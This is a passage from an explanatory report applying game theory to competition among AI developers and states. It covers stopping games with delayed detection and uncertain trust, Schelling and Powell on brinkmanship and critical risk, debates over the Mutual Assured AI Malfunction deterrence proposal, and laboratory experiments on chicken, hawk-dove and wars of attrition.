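There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms share a prize that grows with technology, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. With one set of values they plot, two equally advanced firms each gain at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time by continuing, while the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and rises. The ceiling is where the disaster rate reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 units of time. The floor is at about 1.9 units, so competition could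 take the technology almost twice as far as a single firm would.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that there is always an equilibrium in which one firm is the *designated first stopper*. This firm chooses the best date for itself to stop, knowing how its rival will respond, and the rival waits for it to stop. The rival may then continue alone for a while, and always does at least as well as the firm that stopped first. Either firm could have the role, so the payoffs again don't determine which firm yields.

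In any equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different dates below it. In the example of the shared prize, the designated first stopper continues to the ceiling if a lead brings only a modest advantage, but stops sooner if a small lead wins most of the prize. In the second case, its rival quickly gains most of the prize, has little more to win, and also stops before the ceiling.

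### When a stop takes time to notice

Suppose next that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh write ω for the rate at which the news arrives, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't be sure whether its rival is still racing or has stopped.

In the main numerical example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of α = 0.5 as its own technology advances and shrink at a rate of β = 0.25 as its rival's does. The disaster rate is λ = 1, and the firms discount future profits at r = 0.1. Because λ is larger than α, a firm that knows its rival has stopped should stop too. If each firm could instantly see whether the other had stopped, both would stop at the start.

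The value of each outcome, as a multiple of a firm's current profits, is as follows.

| Outcome for one firm | Formula | Value if ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and this firm stops when it notices | (r + ω) / (r(r + ω + λ − α)) | 6.9 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival stops when it notices | (r + ω) / (r(r + ω + λ + β)) | 4.7 |
| Both firms race forever | 1 / (r + λ − α + β) | 1.2 |
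| This firm stops now, and the rival never stops | 1 / (r + λ + β) | 0.7 |

Both firms would most like to stop together, but otherwise each would rather stop second than first. The two formulas differ only in their last term. Until the second firm stops, its profits grow at the rate α while the first firm's shrink at the rate β, and both face the same risk of disaster. A firm that expects its rival to stop soon therefore has a reason to wait, even though waiting endangers both.

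If news travels slowly enough, neither firm may ever stop. Racing forever is an equilibrium if stopping first is worth no more than racing forever. Setting these two values equal gives the critical detection rate:

ω = rα / (λ − α + β) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 1/15.

Below this rate, both firms racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, but so is stopping together. Above it, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless disaster comes first.

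At a rate of 1/15, news of a stop takes 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, while disaster strikes after an average of 1, so the rival would learn of the stop before a disaster only one time in 16. Stopping first can still be worthwhile because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. The critical rate falls as the technology becomes more dangerous, because the added danger lowers the value of racing forever by more than it lowers the value of stopping first. It rises if firms gain more from their own progress or care less about the future.

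Faster news also shortens the wait. When ω is large, the advantage of stopping second is roughly (α + β)/(rω), or 7.5/ω, while the loss from joint delay stays at about 7.5 per unit of time. As in the classical game, the rate at which firms stop depends on the loss from waiting divided by the advantage of stopping second, so it grows in proportion to ω. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot, meaning how far the technology goes past the ceiling, is at most of order 1/ω, so once detection is fast, doubling its speed roughly halves this limit.

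The guarantee requires much faster detection than the critical rate of 1/15. With the values above, the general bound applies only if ω is larger than about 18, which means an average delay of about a twentieth of the expected time to disaster. When ω is 100, the bound limits the expected overshoot to 0.18 units of time, and thus the chance of disaster to about 18%. When ω is between 1/15 and about 18, the firms are certain to stop eventually if they survive, but the bound doesn't limit how long they take.

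### When the rival may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then add the kind of doubt about a rival that selects an equilibrium in the classical game. Each firm is either rational, with the payoffs above, or "crazy", meaning it never stops. The odds that a rival is rational measure how much the firms trust each other, with odds of 1 meaning an even chance.

A rational firm can stop at once, expecting a rational rival to do the same without waiting for news, or it can stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow when it notices. These options require different amounts of trust, which creates three zones. When ω is 0.5, the zones are as follows.

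| Odds that the rival is rational | Chance that the rival is rational | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.096 | Below 8.7% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 0.096 to 0.21 | 8.7% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever |
| Above 0.21 | Above 17% | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and stopping together at once still is |

In the high-trust zone, two rational firms might still fail to stop, because each may randomize and hope the other stops first. The chance that both race forever is at most the square of 0.21 divided by the odds. With odds of 1, this limit is about 4%.

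Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But when firms should be stopping together, it tempts them to continue, because they lose less by waiting for proof.

Suppose the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, or about one chance in twelve. The table treats the decision as a single choice between stopping now and waiting for news. Its values come from the formulas above, averaged over the two types of rival, and its letters are those of the one-shot game.

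| This firm | A rational rival | ω = 0.4 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for news | Stops now | T = 1.49 | T = 1.65 | T = 1.75 |
| Stops now | Stops now | R = 1.51 | R = 1.51 | R = 1.51 |
| Stops now | Waits for news | S = 0.92 | S = 1.07 | S = 1.20 |
| Waits for news | Waits for news | P = 1.18 | P = 1.18 | P = 1.18 |

At ω = 0.4, the game is a stag hunt, and rational firms can stop together. Once ω passes about 0.43, T is larger than R, so each firm prefers to wait for proof, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone races until disaster. Once ω passes about 1.79, S is larger than P, so stopping first is worthwhile even if the rival waits, and the game becomes chicken. One rational firm can stop first and the other can follow, but each would prefer the other to go first.

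In this example, an inspection scheme that cut the average delay from 2.5 units of time to 1 would therefore do harm, while one that cut it to 0.5 could help. With these parameters, this reversal occurs only within a narrow range of trust, at odds between about 0.07 and 0.13. At odds of 0.2, faster detection makes stopping first worthwhile before it makes waiting for proof tempting, so it never leaves racing forever as the only equilibrium.

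Even where faster detection helps, it may not help much. At odds of 0.09 and ω = 2, Fudenberg and Koh's limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is 90%. With instant detection it is still 30%. More importantly, a single crazy firm makes disaster certain, because the risk continues as long as anyone is racing. If each firm has a one in twelve chance of being rational, both are rational less than 1% of the time. Better detection doesn't help in the other cases, whereas making firms more likely to be willing to stop would reduce the danger directly.

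### What the model leaves out

Firms in this model cannot restart after they stop. Fudenberg and Koh justify this by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure, and leave restarting for future work. Allowing it could make firms either more or less willing to stop. A firm would risk less by stopping first, since it could start again if its rival did not follow. But it would also be less reassured when its rival stopped, and each firm would have to keep watching the other.

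The assumption that only the most advanced system matters is equally important. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the risk increase with the number of firms still developing. When firms observe each other instantly, the technology still cannot pass the point where a firm racing alone against a frozen rival would stop. They do not extend their results on delay and trust to this case. In the numerical example, the underlying race would be a game of chicken if a lone racer created a disaster rate below 0.5 and a second racer added more than 0.5, so the second would have to add more risk than the first created, as in the RAND model.

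The same appendix considers a danger that remains after development stops, for example because the finished systems are themselves unsafe. Stopping then prevents only further increases in risk. In the main example, where the disaster rate is constant, stopping would not make anyone safer, so neither firm would have a reason to stop.

The model also leaves out safety research, so waiting never makes the technology safer. In the model, the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, and reports that a rival has stopped are always accurate. A real developer might announce a stop while continuing in secret, or stop training large systems while still improving its methods. Its rival would then have to decide whether to believe the announcement and what counts as stopping.

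## Brinkmanship: using shared risk to make the other side yield

In a war of attrition, each side waits for the other to stop. A side can try to shorten the wait through *brinkmanship*, which means deliberately raising the risk of a shared disaster until the other side yields. The theory comes from the study of nuclear crises, in which a state that backs down usually escapes the danger. But a developer that drops out of an AI race is still exposed to the danger from its rival's project, so it takes a much stronger threat to frighten a developer into stopping while its rival continues.

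### Threats that leave something to chance

If two states can each destroy the other no matter who strikes first, neither has much reason to believe the other's threat to start a war, since the war would destroy them both. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks why such states can still put pressure on each other.

Thomas Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), was that a state can threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. Such a threat "leaves something to chance" because the threatener only partly controls the final decision (Schelling, 1980). During a crisis, a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread signal could start a war that neither government chose. A state that escalates the crisis makes such an accident more likely. Its rival can believe in that danger without believing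 that anyone would start a war on purpose.

Schelling notes that to create this risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as entering a limited war or bringing new weapons into one. It can't just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. If nothing goes wrong, that doesn't show that the danger was small, any more than surviving one round of Russian roulette shows that the game is safe.

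One of Schelling's examples is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and won't slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This works because speeding might kill them both but probably won't. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never go that fast.

A threatener can also make a threat smaller by leaving the punishment to chance. Suppose that a rival gains 1 if it defies a threat and escapes punishment, loses 9 if it is punished, and gets 0 if it complies. It complies if the chance of punishment is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threatener gets 1 if the rival complies, 0 if the rival defies the threat and goes unpunished, and −9 if it carries out the punishment. Suppose also that the rival has a one in five chance of defying any threat, perhaps because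 it misunderstands. Threatening certain punishment is worth −1 to the threatener on average, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a just over 10% chance of punishment is worth about 0.62.

### Critical risk

That 10% is the rival's *critical risk*, the highest probability of a clash it will accept before it prefers to yield. Daniel Ellsberg developed the idea in lectures in Boston in March 1959, one of which became *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*.

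The calculation uses the payoffs of chicken. A side that holds out gets P if there is a clash, which happens with probability c, and T if the other side gives way. A side that yields gets S. Holding out is better if

(1 − c)T + cP > S, or c < (T − S) / (T − P).

The numerator is what the side gives up by yielding instead of winning. The denominator is the gap between winning and a clash.

Powell calls the same quantity a state's *resolve*. If winning is worth 1, backing down −1 and nuclear war −19, a state's resolve is 2/20, or 10%. If backing down were worth −3 instead, its resolve would be 20%. A worse war would lower its resolve. Two states with equally destructive arsenals can therefore differ in resolve because one cares more about the matter in dispute.

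### Raising the risk in turn

In Powell's model, no crisis occurs if both states know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute state knows that its rival will outlast it, even if it doesn't know the rival's exact critical risk. It would gain nothing by running any risk, so it yields at the start. A crisis occurs only when each state thinks it may be the more resolute one.

Suppose that, with the same payoffs, each turn of the crisis adds a 2% chance of war. For a state that stays in one more turn, this risk lowers the expected payoff by 0.36, which is 2% of the gap between backing down (−1) and war (−19). If the rival then yields, the state gets 1 instead of −1, a gain of 2. Staying in is therefore worthwhile if the state thinks the rival is more than about 18% likely to yield that turn. Each time the rival holds on, the state learns that the rival is tougher than it seemed and lowers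 its estimate of that likelihood. Eventually one state backs down, unless war breaks out first.

Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which both bidders pay the lower bid, because the state that quits first determines how much risk both have run. States in his model stop well short of their critical risk, the most they would accept in return for certain victory, because an extra turn only improves their chance of victory. In one example, a state with a resolve of 10% sees an even chance that its rival's resolve is no higher, and it ends up running a risk of only about 1.5%.

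If the danger climbs faster, both states drop out sooner and the total risk they run stays the same, a result Powell credits to the economist Barry Nalebuff. The result assumes that they can stop as soon as they want, which might not be true of a fast-moving AI project.

If both states have the same reputation, the more resolute one holds out longer. But a state also holds out longer if its rival thinks it is tough, and gives up sooner if it thinks its rival is tough, so a less resolute state with a reputation for toughness can win. Powell's earlier paper, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, models the states as bargaining step by step. In that model, greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and can even lower its expected payoff. Powell concludes that describing brinkmanship as a contest of resolve is misleading.

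Protecting one side from the disaster can make the disaster more likely. Powell's example is a US missile defence. With the numbers above, a shield that halved the expected damage would raise a state's resolve from 10% to 19%. Powell finds that the United States would press its rivals harder and that it would often be less clear which side was more resolute. The chance of a nuclear weapon hitting the country would rise unless the shield was extremely good. A state that expected to survive an AI disaster better than its rival might behave the same way. In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, by contrast, reducing the harm one side would suffer in a disaster makes its rival more likely to race.

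Military strength plays almost no part in these models. In a later model, Powell assumes that using more force puts more pressure on the other side but also raises the risk of losing control. The challenger in that model uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

### How much risk would make an AI developer yield

In the worked example, T is 0.20, R is 0, S is −0.72 and P is −0.96. One developer threatens to race if its rival does. The rival gives in if the risk of both racing is high enough, and how high it must be depends on what the first developer will do once the rival has given in.

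| If the rival stops, the threatener | Rival's payoff from stopping | Chance of a clash needed to make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Races on | −0.72 | 79% |
| Is equally likely to race on or stop | −0.36 | 48% |
| Stops too | 0 | 17% |

The first figure, (T − S)/(T − P), is high because stopping alone leaves the rival only slightly better off than if both sides race. The threatener would have to be very likely to race for the rival to yield, so a threat that leaves something to chance hardly helps.

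The last figure is (T − R)/(T − P). The threat is now much easier to make. Deliberately joining a race would lower the threatener's payoff by 0.24, but a 17% chance of joining lowers it by only 0.04 on average. If the threat succeeds, both sides pause, and the threatener's payoff is 0.72 higher than if it restrained while the rival raced. The threat is therefore worth making if it has more than about a 5% chance of success.

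But the rival must also believe that the threatener will stop racing if the rival does. Schelling's driver has no reason to keep speeding once the gun is out of the window, whereas a developer gains 0.20 by racing after its rival has stopped. Each ten percentage points of doubt about the threatener's promise to stop raises the chance of a clash needed to make the rival yield by about six points.

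Making one's own project more dangerous makes it slightly easier to obtain a joint pause but slightly harder to make the rival stop alone. If the threatener's risk of failure rises from 8% to 9%, the chance of a clash needed to obtain a joint pause falls from 17% to 16%, while the chance needed to make the rival stop alone rises from 79% to 81%. The added danger makes racing worse for the rival, but it also makes stopping alone worse, because the more dangerous project would then go ahead.

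### Pledges, sunk investment and automation

Brinkmanship is one of several ways to make a costly threat believable. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up something to forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. AI developers and governments could try similar methods, though some would be hard to use.

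A public pledge to win the race puts the speaker's reputation at stake. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this *tying hands*, the political scientist James Fearon's term for making oneself worse off if one later breaks one's word. In the worked example, a developer whose rival is racing would prefer to race too only if the penalty for breaking its pledge exceeded 0.24. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters would probably be more willing to punish a leader who promised to beat that adversary and then held back. If so, pledges to race are easier to make believable than pledges to stop.

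Sunk investment commits a developer to racing less than it seems to, because the money is gone whether the developer races or restrains. It changes which choice is better only if it makes continuing cheaper or stopping more expensive, for example because the company has borrowed money that it can repay only by winning. In Fearon's example, mobilizing troops costs a state money immediately and also makes fighting more attractive by improving its chances if war comes.

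A developer could also hand the decision to an automated system programmed to keep racing as long as the rival does. This would work as a threat only if no one could override the system and the rival knew that. Patell and Guest describe a problem with a related device, which would automatically disable a country's own military or AI assets if that country struck first. An aggressive government may get around the device if officials can interrupt it, but a false signal could be disastrous if they can't. An automated racing system could likewise keep a dangerous race going because of a false signal about the rival.

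The most useful commitment would be to match the rival, racing if it races and stopping if it stops. In the worked example, a developer making this commitment must face a penalty of more than 0.24 for stopping while the rival races, and more than 0.20 for racing while the rival stops. If one developer visibly binds itself, its rival has to choose between both racing, worth −0.96, and both stopping, worth 0, so it stops. If both bind themselves, the game becomes a stag hunt, and both may still race.

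### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence in an AI race relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain lasting dominance through AI before it succeeded. They would do so because the rival could dominate them if it kept control of its system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Any state that expected to be sabotaged would therefore hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

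They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on a rival's AI developers
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on those sites
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think defending a project would be very difficult. Burying a large datacenter could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They believe MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, and they want states to make that situation safer by agreeing on the rungs of the escalation ladder, placing datacenters far from cities and allowing inspections.

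Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to produce a standoff in which no state bids for dominance, while ordinary uses of AI continue. The standoff would postpone superintelligence for a time and give states a reason to accept inspections. A joint pause isn't an equilibrium in chicken, but MAIM would make it one by adding a third option, disabling the rival's project.

A small extension of the worked example shows when this could succeed. Suppose one developer restrains and will sabotage the other if it races. Sabotage works 80% of the time, in which case nobody gets the system. Every attack also leads to war with probability e, and war lowers each side's payoff by a further 9.

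- Racing is worth 0.2 × 0.20 − 9e, or 0.04 − 9e, compared with 0 for a joint pause. The racer is deterred if e is above about 0.4%.
- Attacking is worth 0.2 × (−0.72) − 9e, compared with −0.72 for doing nothing. The attacker will carry out the threat if e is below 6.4%.

Between these limits, the threat is both frightening and believable. Without a risk of war, the racer would still gain a little by trying, since a failed attempt would leave it no worse off than a pause. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues similarly objected to MAIM on the grounds that losing a project to sabotage is about as bad as giving it up. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja replied to this and other criticisms. They argue that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal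 its intentions.

### What critics say about visibility, red lines and escalation

The threat of sabotage can deter a project only if other states can see the project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state might hide its datacenters or spread the work over many sites, and that rivals might misjudge how threatening even a visible project is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading projects need datacenters too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that most AI companies have poor security. They accept that poor visibility could provoke an early or mistaken attack, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that inspections would reduce it.

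Their reply makes a stronger case that states can find a large project than that they can tell what it is for. Schelling compares some threats to a watchdog that may also bite people who aren't trespassing. If states often attacked harmless projects by mistake, a state would have less reason to keep its own project harmless.

Wildeford and Delaney also see no clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and perhaps no single step would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis, another critic, had argued that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections.

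They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, because a state could have other reasons not to attack the grid. Schelling's theory supports their claim better. He imagines a series of trip wires, each of which might set off a war, so that the danger grows as an aggressor advances and no single wire has to be decisive. But a project can approach full autonomy gradually, by giving AI a little more of the research each month. For deterrence to work in the same way, each increase would have to noticeably raise the risk of sabotage.

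The objection about escalation is that the attacker may be too afraid of retaliation to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might not believe their threats. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance causes the danger, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect more governments to accept this view as they come to understand the stakes. Escalating in small steps would also let a state show its concern before doing anything drastic.

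This disagreement is largely about the attacker's critical risk, the highest risk of war it will accept. In the illustration, that is 6.4% if losing the race means only missing the prize, and 80% if the attacker thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Hendrycks and Khoja assume something close to the second case, in which the underlying race wouldn't be a game of chicken. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will be so sure of what superintelligence can do.

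Research on nuclear crises suggests which attacks would make the most believable threats. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger must be able to achieve its military aim without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect if a limited conventional threat is to work against a nuclear-armed state. Covert sabotage is more likely than a missile strike to stay below such thresholds. But it may do less damage, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that a developer could rebuild or move its project.

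They also mention that the United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its datacenters and conceal its progress, but they call this strategy risky. It would also bring back the danger that both sides commit themselves, one to retaliate and the other to attack.

### Promising not to use an advantage

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could earn that trust through restraint, by which they mean a commitment rather than slower development. The United States would commit not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage, to persuade them not to attack before it gets one.

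In their models, state A will soon have such an advantage, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A sends a costly signal, and state B then decides whether to attack. Suppose each side would lose 3 in a war. If A exploited its advantage, B would lose 30, an aggressive A would gain 10, and a restrained A would gain nothing.

B cannot learn A's intentions from money A spends in advance. A restrained A would pay up to 3 to prevent a war. An aggressive A would pay up to 13, because peace would also give it the chance to gain 10. The aggressive A can therefore match any payment a restrained A would make.

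A penalty imposed on A only if it exploits its advantage is more promising. If the penalty is at least 10, even an aggressive A does better by keeping its word, so B doesn't need to know which kind of state it faces. If the penalty is smaller, B has to worry that A is aggressive or will become so under new leaders. B then attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 3/30, or 10%.

Real governments would be less certain than B about whether A will gain an advantage, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose B instead sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that A would then get it, and a 50% chance that A would exploit it. The overall danger is 12.5%, so B attacks. If A's signals reduce the last chance to 30%, the danger falls to 7.5% and B holds back. Patell and Guest suggest that several modest measures might together achieve this, such as appointing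 officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or giving Congress more control over first strikes. They warn that special rules for AI weapons could have the opposite effect, because rivals might take them as a sign that such weapons were close.

Against a rival that is sure of the danger, the penalty would have to match the value of dominating the world. A sum that looks enormous today might mean little to a country whose economy AI had transformed. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

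A similar deposit might work better for a promise to stop racing. Like a charge on a lone racer, it would only have to exceed the gain from racing alone, which is 0.20 in the worked example. The other side would also have to detect the race in time.

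## Experiments with human players

Economists test predictions about who yields by having people play games for small sums of money. Players change how they play when their own payoffs change, although in a mixed equilibrium they should not. When two separate groups play hawk-dove against each other, one group tends to mostly fight and the other to mostly yield. In wars of attrition, people often give up sooner than the theory predicts. One recent experiment presents its game as a technology race, but the game does not have the payoffs of chicken.

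### Raising one player's payoff

Experimenters usually test the mixed equilibrium with *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The game's only equilibrium is mixed, so there is no question of which equilibrium the players will reach.

If every win is worth the same, each player should choose heads half the time. Suppose the experimenter then makes a match on heads worth four times as much to the matcher as a match on tails. The matcher should still choose heads half the time, because only that keeps the other player indifferent between heads and tails. The other player should now choose heads only 20% of the time.

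In *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, Ochs (1995) made a heads match worth one, four or nine times as much as a tails match. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role but meeting randomly chosen opponents. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) report in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* that matchers chose heads more often when it was worth more to them. In the version with a payoff of four, according to Turocy (2016) in *Doing statistical game theory*, matchers chose heads 52.7% of the time in the first 16 rounds, 57.3% in the next 16 and 61.0% in the 16 after that. The figure fell to 45.5% in the next four rounds, but four rounds are too few to show that the players had learned the equilibrium.

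The effect was much larger when people played only once. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) paid the matcher 80 cents for either kind of match and 40 cents for a mismatch, then changed only the payoff for matching on heads. The table also includes results from an experiment with Caltech students by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, which Goeree and colleagues reprint.

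| Experiment | Matcher's payoff for matching on heads / tails | Matchers choosing heads (equilibrium: 50%) | Other players choosing heads | Equilibrium for other players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, average of all rounds | 4 / 1 | 56% | 35% | 20% |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber | 40 / 10 | 55% | 33% | 20% |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber | 90 / 10 | 64% | 23% | 10% |
| Goeree and Holt, played once | 80 / 80 | 48% | 48% | 50% |
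| Goeree and Holt, played once | 320 / 80 | 96% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Goeree and Holt, played once | 44 / 80 | 8% | 80% | 91% |

When one player's payoff changes, the mixed equilibrium predicts that player's behaviour wrongly. It is roughly right about the other player, whose choices shift in the predicted direction, though usually by less than predicted. Noisy-choice models, in which people choose the better option more often but not always, fit both players' behaviour better, especially when the models also allow for risk aversion.

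The part of the prediction that succeeds in matching pennies doesn't carry over to chicken. When a matcher chooses heads more often in matching pennies, the other player's best reply is tails, which is also what the equilibrium predicts. In chicken, the best reply to a developer who races more is to race less, but the mixed equilibrium predicts that the rival of a developer whose project becomes safer will race more. Suppose that the developers in the worked example make noisy choices, and that each picks an option that is better by 0.20 about 73% of the time. Each then races 48% of the time. If the risk of developer 1's project falls from 8% to 7%, developer 1 races 65% of the time and its rival 39%, whereas in the mixed equilibrium the rival would race 66% of the time. With noisy choices, the total risk of disaster falls only slightly, from 7.6% to 7.5%. People who play as they do in matching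 pennies would therefore not produce the perverse effect of safety improvements in this example.

### One group or two

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested which player yields, something matching pennies can't show because neither player in that game has a reason to yield. The experiment used hawk-dove payoffs of T = 15, R = 9, S = 3 and P = 0. In the mixed equilibrium, players choose hawk two thirds of the time. In the asymmetric equilibria, the hawk gets five times as much as the dove, which gives the dove a strong motive to resist.

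The experimenters ran eight sessions at the University of California, Santa Cruz, seven with 12 undergraduates and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods, during which players could switch between hawk and dove at any time and watch their earnings change. Players saw the options labelled only as A and B. In half the periods, each player's payoff depended on the average choice of all the other players. In the other half, the experimenters divided the players into two fixed groups, and each player's payoff depended only on the average choice in the other group. Players knew that both arrangements existed, but not which one was in use.

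| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Two thirds play hawk | One group all hawks, the other all doves |
| Gap in hawk play between the two sets of players at the end of a period | 23 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| Earnings at the end of a period, as a share of the maximum possible | 55% | 77% |

When people played in one group, they reached the mixed equilibrium within seconds and stayed there. The 23-point gap in the table is close to the 21 points that chance alone would produce. When the same people played in two groups, they moved towards an asymmetric equilibrium, although one or two players in each group usually did not.

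The matching rule determines whose choices a player adjusts to. In a single group, if more than two thirds play hawk, everyone does better as a dove, so some players switch and the share of hawks falls back. With two groups, suppose that slightly more than two thirds of the first group and slightly fewer than two thirds of the second play hawk. Members of the second group now do better as doves and members of the first do better as hawks, so each adjustment widens the gap between the groups.

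Two named AI developers resemble the two groups because each responds only to its rival's conduct. The experiment so supports using the asymmetric equilibria to model their race, and the mixed equilibrium to model a race among many developers who can't tell their roles apart.

Chance partly determined which group yielded. At the start of every period, the software assigned each player a random action. When these actions recreated the previous period's division, with more than two thirds of one group playing hawk and less than two thirds of the other, the same group ended up hawkish about 90% of the time. When they reversed the division, either group was about equally likely to end up hawkish. The random starting actions could therefore undo a convention the players had followed a minute earlier.

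The single-group periods also fit Harsanyi's idea that a mixed equilibrium can describe people who don't randomize. Most players seem to have specialized, with about twice as many favouring hawk as dove. Oprea and colleagues found no sign that people avoided hawk because its payoffs varied more. By contrast, in another game that Goeree and colleagues ran with 68 people, players in one of the two roles took the riskier option only 35% of the time, compared with 53% in equilibrium.

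The split takes time to form, and two AI developers may not have that time. Two-group periods began with a surge of hawk play in both groups, even late in a session, after players had seen many splits. Oprea and colleagues suspect that this was a kind of vendetta, and they ask whether smaller groups would prolong it. In a 1996 experiment, Friedman ran only 10 to 16 rounds of each game. Two groups playing hawk-dove ended up close to an asymmetric equilibrium in 14% of cases and stayed near the mixed one in 81%. He also found that people were more likely to depart from the theory, for instance by cooperating, when a group had fewer than six members.

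Results may also depend on whether players face an average or a single opponent. Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, studied two games whose only equilibrium is mixed, and found that it predicted behaviour relatively well when each player faced the average of a population. Two AI developers face each other directly, so one's decision to race would be obvious to the other and might be meant as a threat. A student who switched to hawk hardly changed the average that the other group saw, and so had little reason to try to intimidate anyone.

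Both groups in the Santa Cruz experiment had the same payoffs, whereas real rivals are rarely equal. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq consider two populations competing for a scarce resource and argue that making one of them stronger need not make coordination harder. One reason is that the weaker side then loses less when coordination fails.

### How long people hold out

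Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, compared wars of attrition, in which the winner pays only until the loser stops, with a contest in which each player pays its full bid. People bid more than predicted when they had to pay their full bid, as they had in many earlier experiments. In the war of attrition they bid less than predicted, which means they conceded sooner.

Some players named a stopping time in advance, while others decided when to leave as the contest unfolded. Kirchkamp reports in an earlier version of *Less fighting than expected* that people conceded too soon, particularly when they decided during the contest. AI developers also decide whether to stop as the race unfolds.

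Players don't concede early in every experiment. In *War of Attrition* (2013), Oprea, Wilson and Zillante tested the game from Fudenberg and Tirole's model of firms leaving a market. Players with high costs tended to leave first, as the model predicts, and exit times were close to the predictions. That game has a single equilibrium, which may make it easier to learn.

If rivals do concede early, a dangerous race would end sooner than the classical model implies. But early concessions would also reward holding out, which gains a player nothing on average in the classical equilibrium, so a developer that noticed the pattern would have a reason to wait longer. Players in the laboratory also see themselves steadily losing money while they wait, whereas a developer that keeps racing may see its revenue rise and not see the danger. It could therefore lack the discomfort that makes people in a laboratory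 give up.

### An experiment framed as a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026, reports an experiment in which each participant represented a company in a "technological race" against one other participant. The instructions did not mention AI. The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338.

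In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only the winner could suffer a setback, which did not affect the other player.

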